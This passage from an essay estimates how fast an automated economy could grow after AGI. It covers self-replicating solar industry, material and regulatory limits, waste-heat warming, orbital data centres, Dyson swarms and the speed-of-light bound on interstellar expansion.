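Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre that would roll out across the ground and last only a year. With iron-based batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Allowing for the factories that make it and production delays, the system could double in 16 days. Across four such designs, the shortest doubling time ranged from about ten days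 to a month, even with 12 days of transport at every link in the supply chain.

No one has built such a system. One of the battery's catalysts would have to last a year, but engineers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The result also covers only the energy supply. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to reproduce because their supply chains are longer. Still, the calculation shows that energy payback needn't limit an automated industry to one doubling a year.

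### Materials and permission

Mining makes little difference to Binder's growth rates because it accounts for only about 1 percent of output. He expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Together with smaller increases for iron and other ores, this would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year.

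Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves. There is far more coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At costs projected for 2030, an economy that instead used solar panels and four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, or in 17 months with nuclear power. One commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

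Once the system reached 100 terawatts, about five times the power people use now, its thin solar films would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Iodine is also available from seawater, and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder's own figures suggest that known copper resources of 1.5 billion tonnes would be enough for about 1,700 terawatts, with panels covering a little over a quarter of the land, although he writes that copper would run short only after they covered most of it. Engineers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, so a shortage would probably force a design change rather than end growth.

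Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move to that task from the other 19. This assumes that they can learn it, which is doubtful for work that takes years of training, such as maintaining the machines that print advanced chips.

Governments could also forbid or slow the expansion. Binder doubts that they could stop it for long, because an automated industry could operate almost anywhere and any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This argument is stronger for steel and robots than for AI chips. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so a few governments could restrict chip production without every country's agreement.

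*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast machines could multiply, but not whether AI will learn to do all the work or whether people will let it.

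### From 20 terawatts to the output of the Sun

Humans now use about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) of power. The physical limits are so much higher that it helps to measure the gap in doublings.

| Source of energy | Power (watts) | Compared with today | Doublings | Years if use doubles yearly | Years if it doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 300-fold | 8 | 8 | 40 |
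| Sunlight on Earth, 2025 estimate | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3,000-fold | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9,000-fold | 13 | 13 | 65 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion-fold | 44 | 44 | 220 |

The second row is the estimate by Davidson and colleagues, and it looks optimistic. The first row uses Binder's figure of 40 watts of electricity per square metre, averaged over day and night. A 3,000-fold increase would take ten times as much power, so engineers would have to cover much of the ocean as well and use far more efficient panels. But the two rows differ by only about three doublings, or three years for an industry that doubles every year.

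The doubling time might also fall as the industry grows. In many industries, costs have halved after between one and ten doublings of production, and in the economy as a whole they have halved after about three. Suppose an automated industry initially takes a year to double, and its doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first twelve doublings would then take 5.6 years instead of 12, and by the end the industry would be doubling every six and a half weeks, about as fast as a rat population. If the doubling time halved after every ten doublings instead, the same growth would take 11 years. Past cost reductions came from human research as well as from experience, so these figures only illustrate how much learning could matter.

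AI could also take a larger share of the energy people already produce. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this could rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent. If AI data centres now draw 30 gigawatts, they use a little under 1 percent. Reaching 10 to 30 percent would then require a 12- to 35-fold increase, which would take four to six years at the recent growth rate of almost 1.9-fold a year.

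This and a 3,000-fold rise in total energy give AI room for about 15 to 17 more doublings on Earth, compared with 18 in the 2025 estimate. Better chips and software would add more doublings.

### The waste-heat limit on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. If the energy comes from fossil fuels, nuclear fission or fusion, it adds to the heat the planet already absorbs from the Sun. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple balance between the heat coming in and the heat going out:

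absorbed sunlight + waste heat = τσT⁴

Each term is in watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and τ accounts for the atmosphere trapping some of the outgoing radiation. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Human energy use adds 0.04 watts per square metre, which raises the temperature by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity now affect the balance nearly 70 times as much.

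The next table applies the formula to larger amounts of energy from fuel.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 0.1°C |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 1.2°C |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 11°C |
| 3,000-fold | 11.6 | 30°C |

These figures are probably too low, because the formula holds the atmosphere and the amount of ice constant. For one set of industrial regions, it gives warming of 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C. The general result still holds that growth on Earth powered by fuel would have to stop after about seven to ten doublings to avoid severe warming, even if nobody emitted any more carbon dioxide.

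Solar power is different because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. Only the light that the ground would have reflected into space is extra heat. Suppose a sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, and the bare ground reflects 30 percent of it while a panel reflects 10 percent. Each square metre of panel then absorbs 40 watts more than the ground would, and produces about 40 watts of electricity. That electricity turns into heat when people use it, but its energy was already part of the sunlight the panel absorbed.

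So each joule of solar electricity adds about one joule of heat. A nuclear power station adds about three, because it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, and a fusion plant that drove steam turbines would be similar. More efficient solar panels would heat the planet less for the same power, and panels on dark ground or the sea might add almost no heat. Solar heating has a maximum, unlike heat from fusion. If the Earth absorbed all the sunlight that reaches it, the formula gives a disastrous 27°C of warming.

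Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. AI's power use of 30 gigawatts would need to double about 16 times to add 1.2°C of warming, which would take about 17 years at the recent pace. Power use would exceed the world's present electricity supply less than halfway through, so growth at that pace would first require the kind of automated industry Binder describes.

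Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year. Data centres' energy use has been growing at about that rate, but the calculation applies the rate to all human energy use from the start. If only data centres grew that fast, they would take about 40 years to use as much energy as humanity does today. The calculation also starts from a surface temperature of about −19°C, which the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from 15°C halves the energy needed to reach boiling, which shortens the estimate by about five years.

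### Data centres in orbit

Computers in space would add no heat to the Earth's surface except through the signals they sent down. Sunlight above the atmosphere provides about 1,360 watts per square metre and is almost constant in a suitable orbit, so a panel there receives nearly seven times as much as one at a sunny site on the ground. US companies have a more immediate reason to be interested, because they face long waits for grid connections and opposition to new data centres.

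According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (2026), projects of this kind have multiplied since 2025, including Google's Suncatcher and Blue Origin's Project Sunrise. Tests have been small. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 and used it to train a small language model in orbit. Google said in 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

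The largest plan is SpaceX's Starmind, a constellation of orbital data centres. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized up to a million of the satellites, each 70 to 75 metres in size (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first one (Canales 2026, *Starmind*). The FCC accepted the company's plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and nearly all of them would orbit higher.

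SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, more than three times what AI data centres now draw in total. It acknowledges in its filing that this would take thousands of launches a year. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of the company's Starship rocket, which had reached orbit only twice at the time. If each launch carried 100 tonnes and each kilogram of satellite supplied 100 watts, 145 launches would add about 1.5 gigawatts a year, a little more than the New Carlisle data centre uses.

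Launch prices would also have to fall a long way. At the same 100 watts per kilogram, a launch price of $4,000 per kilogram, roughly that of a Falcon 9, adds $40 per watt. Binder estimates that a complete data centre on the ground costs about $35 per watt, so launch alone would more than double the cost. Starcloud's chief executive has cited a price of $500 per kilogram, which would add $5 per watt, and the company has also used a figure of $30 per kilogram, which would add 30 cents per watt. In the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, orbital computing costs from one and a half to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground.

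Although space is cold, cooling a satellite is difficult because there is no air or water to carry heat away. The satellite has to radiate its heat, and the power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At 57°C, a good radiator gives off about 600 watts per square metre from each side. A data centre as large as New Carlisle would therefore need about 0.9 square kilometres of two-sided radiators, and somewhat more to allow for heat from the Earth and the Sun. This is still smaller than the area of solar panels it would need, which is about 3 square kilometres. Radiators therefore add weight and cost but don't rule out data centres in space.

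Canales concludes that launch capacity, cooling and the short life of chips would allow a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but SpaceX's own statement about launches supports much of his case. Cheap, frequent launches could change his conclusion. Even then, satellites would ease the shortage of power and building sites but would not increase the number of chips that factories can make.

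### Capturing the Sun's output

Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Capturing the rest would take a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun, called a Dyson swarm after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea in 1960. The swarm would raise the energy supply by 32 doublings beyond the 3,000-fold increase estimated for the Earth.

There is enough material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. At 100 grams per square metre, the same weight as Binder's plastic film, collectors covering that area would have a mass of about 3 × 10²² kilograms, a twelfth of Mercury's. Computers and radiators would add to this. The radiators would need three times the sphere's area to give off the Sun's whole output at room temperature.

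Nobody knows how to dismantle part of a planet, and the first machines would spend months or years travelling there. Once they arrived, factories in space could grow using local material. If they doubled every year, the 32 doublings would take 32 years. Building such a swarm would be a far larger project than anything people have attempted, but it would break no known physical law.

### Why growth among the stars can't stay exponential

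Once a civilization used all the Sun's energy, doubling its energy use again would require another star, or several. The nearest stars like the Sun are a little over four light-years away, so even a machine travelling at almost the speed of light would need more than four years to reach them. If energy use had been doubling every year, its growth would have to slow down immediately.

The slowdown would continue however far the civilization spread. If machines leave the solar system in every direction at the speed of light, c, then after t years they have reached a sphere of volume

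V = (4/3)π(ct)³

The number of stars inside the expanding region grows at most with the cube of time. After 100 years the volume is growing by 3 percent a year, and after 1,000 years by 0.3 percent. Each doubling takes about a quarter as long as all the expansion before it. Exponential growth continues at a constant percentage rate, so it eventually overtakes any cubic curve.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how far a civilization can expand before exponential growth in its energy use would require it to move faster than light. To keep energy use growing at a rate r per year, a civilization filling a sphere of radius X must push the edge outwards at rX/3, which reaches the speed of light when X equals 3c/r. If energy use doubles every year, this happens at 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest stars. If it doubles every five years, the limit is 22 light-years, and at 1 percent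 growth a year it is 300 light-years. At 15 percent growth a year, a civilization that already used all the Sun's energy could double its energy use only about seven more times.

Real expansion would be slower still. Spacecraft have mass, so they can't reach the speed of light, and they would need time to build new industries at each star. Our galaxy's disc is fairly flat, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within it grows more like the square of time than the cube. The expansion of the universe is accelerating and will carry most galaxies permanently out of reach.

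Energy use could grow to the full output of the Sun within known physics. Unending exponential growth beyond the solar system would need new physics, because it requires travel faster than light.
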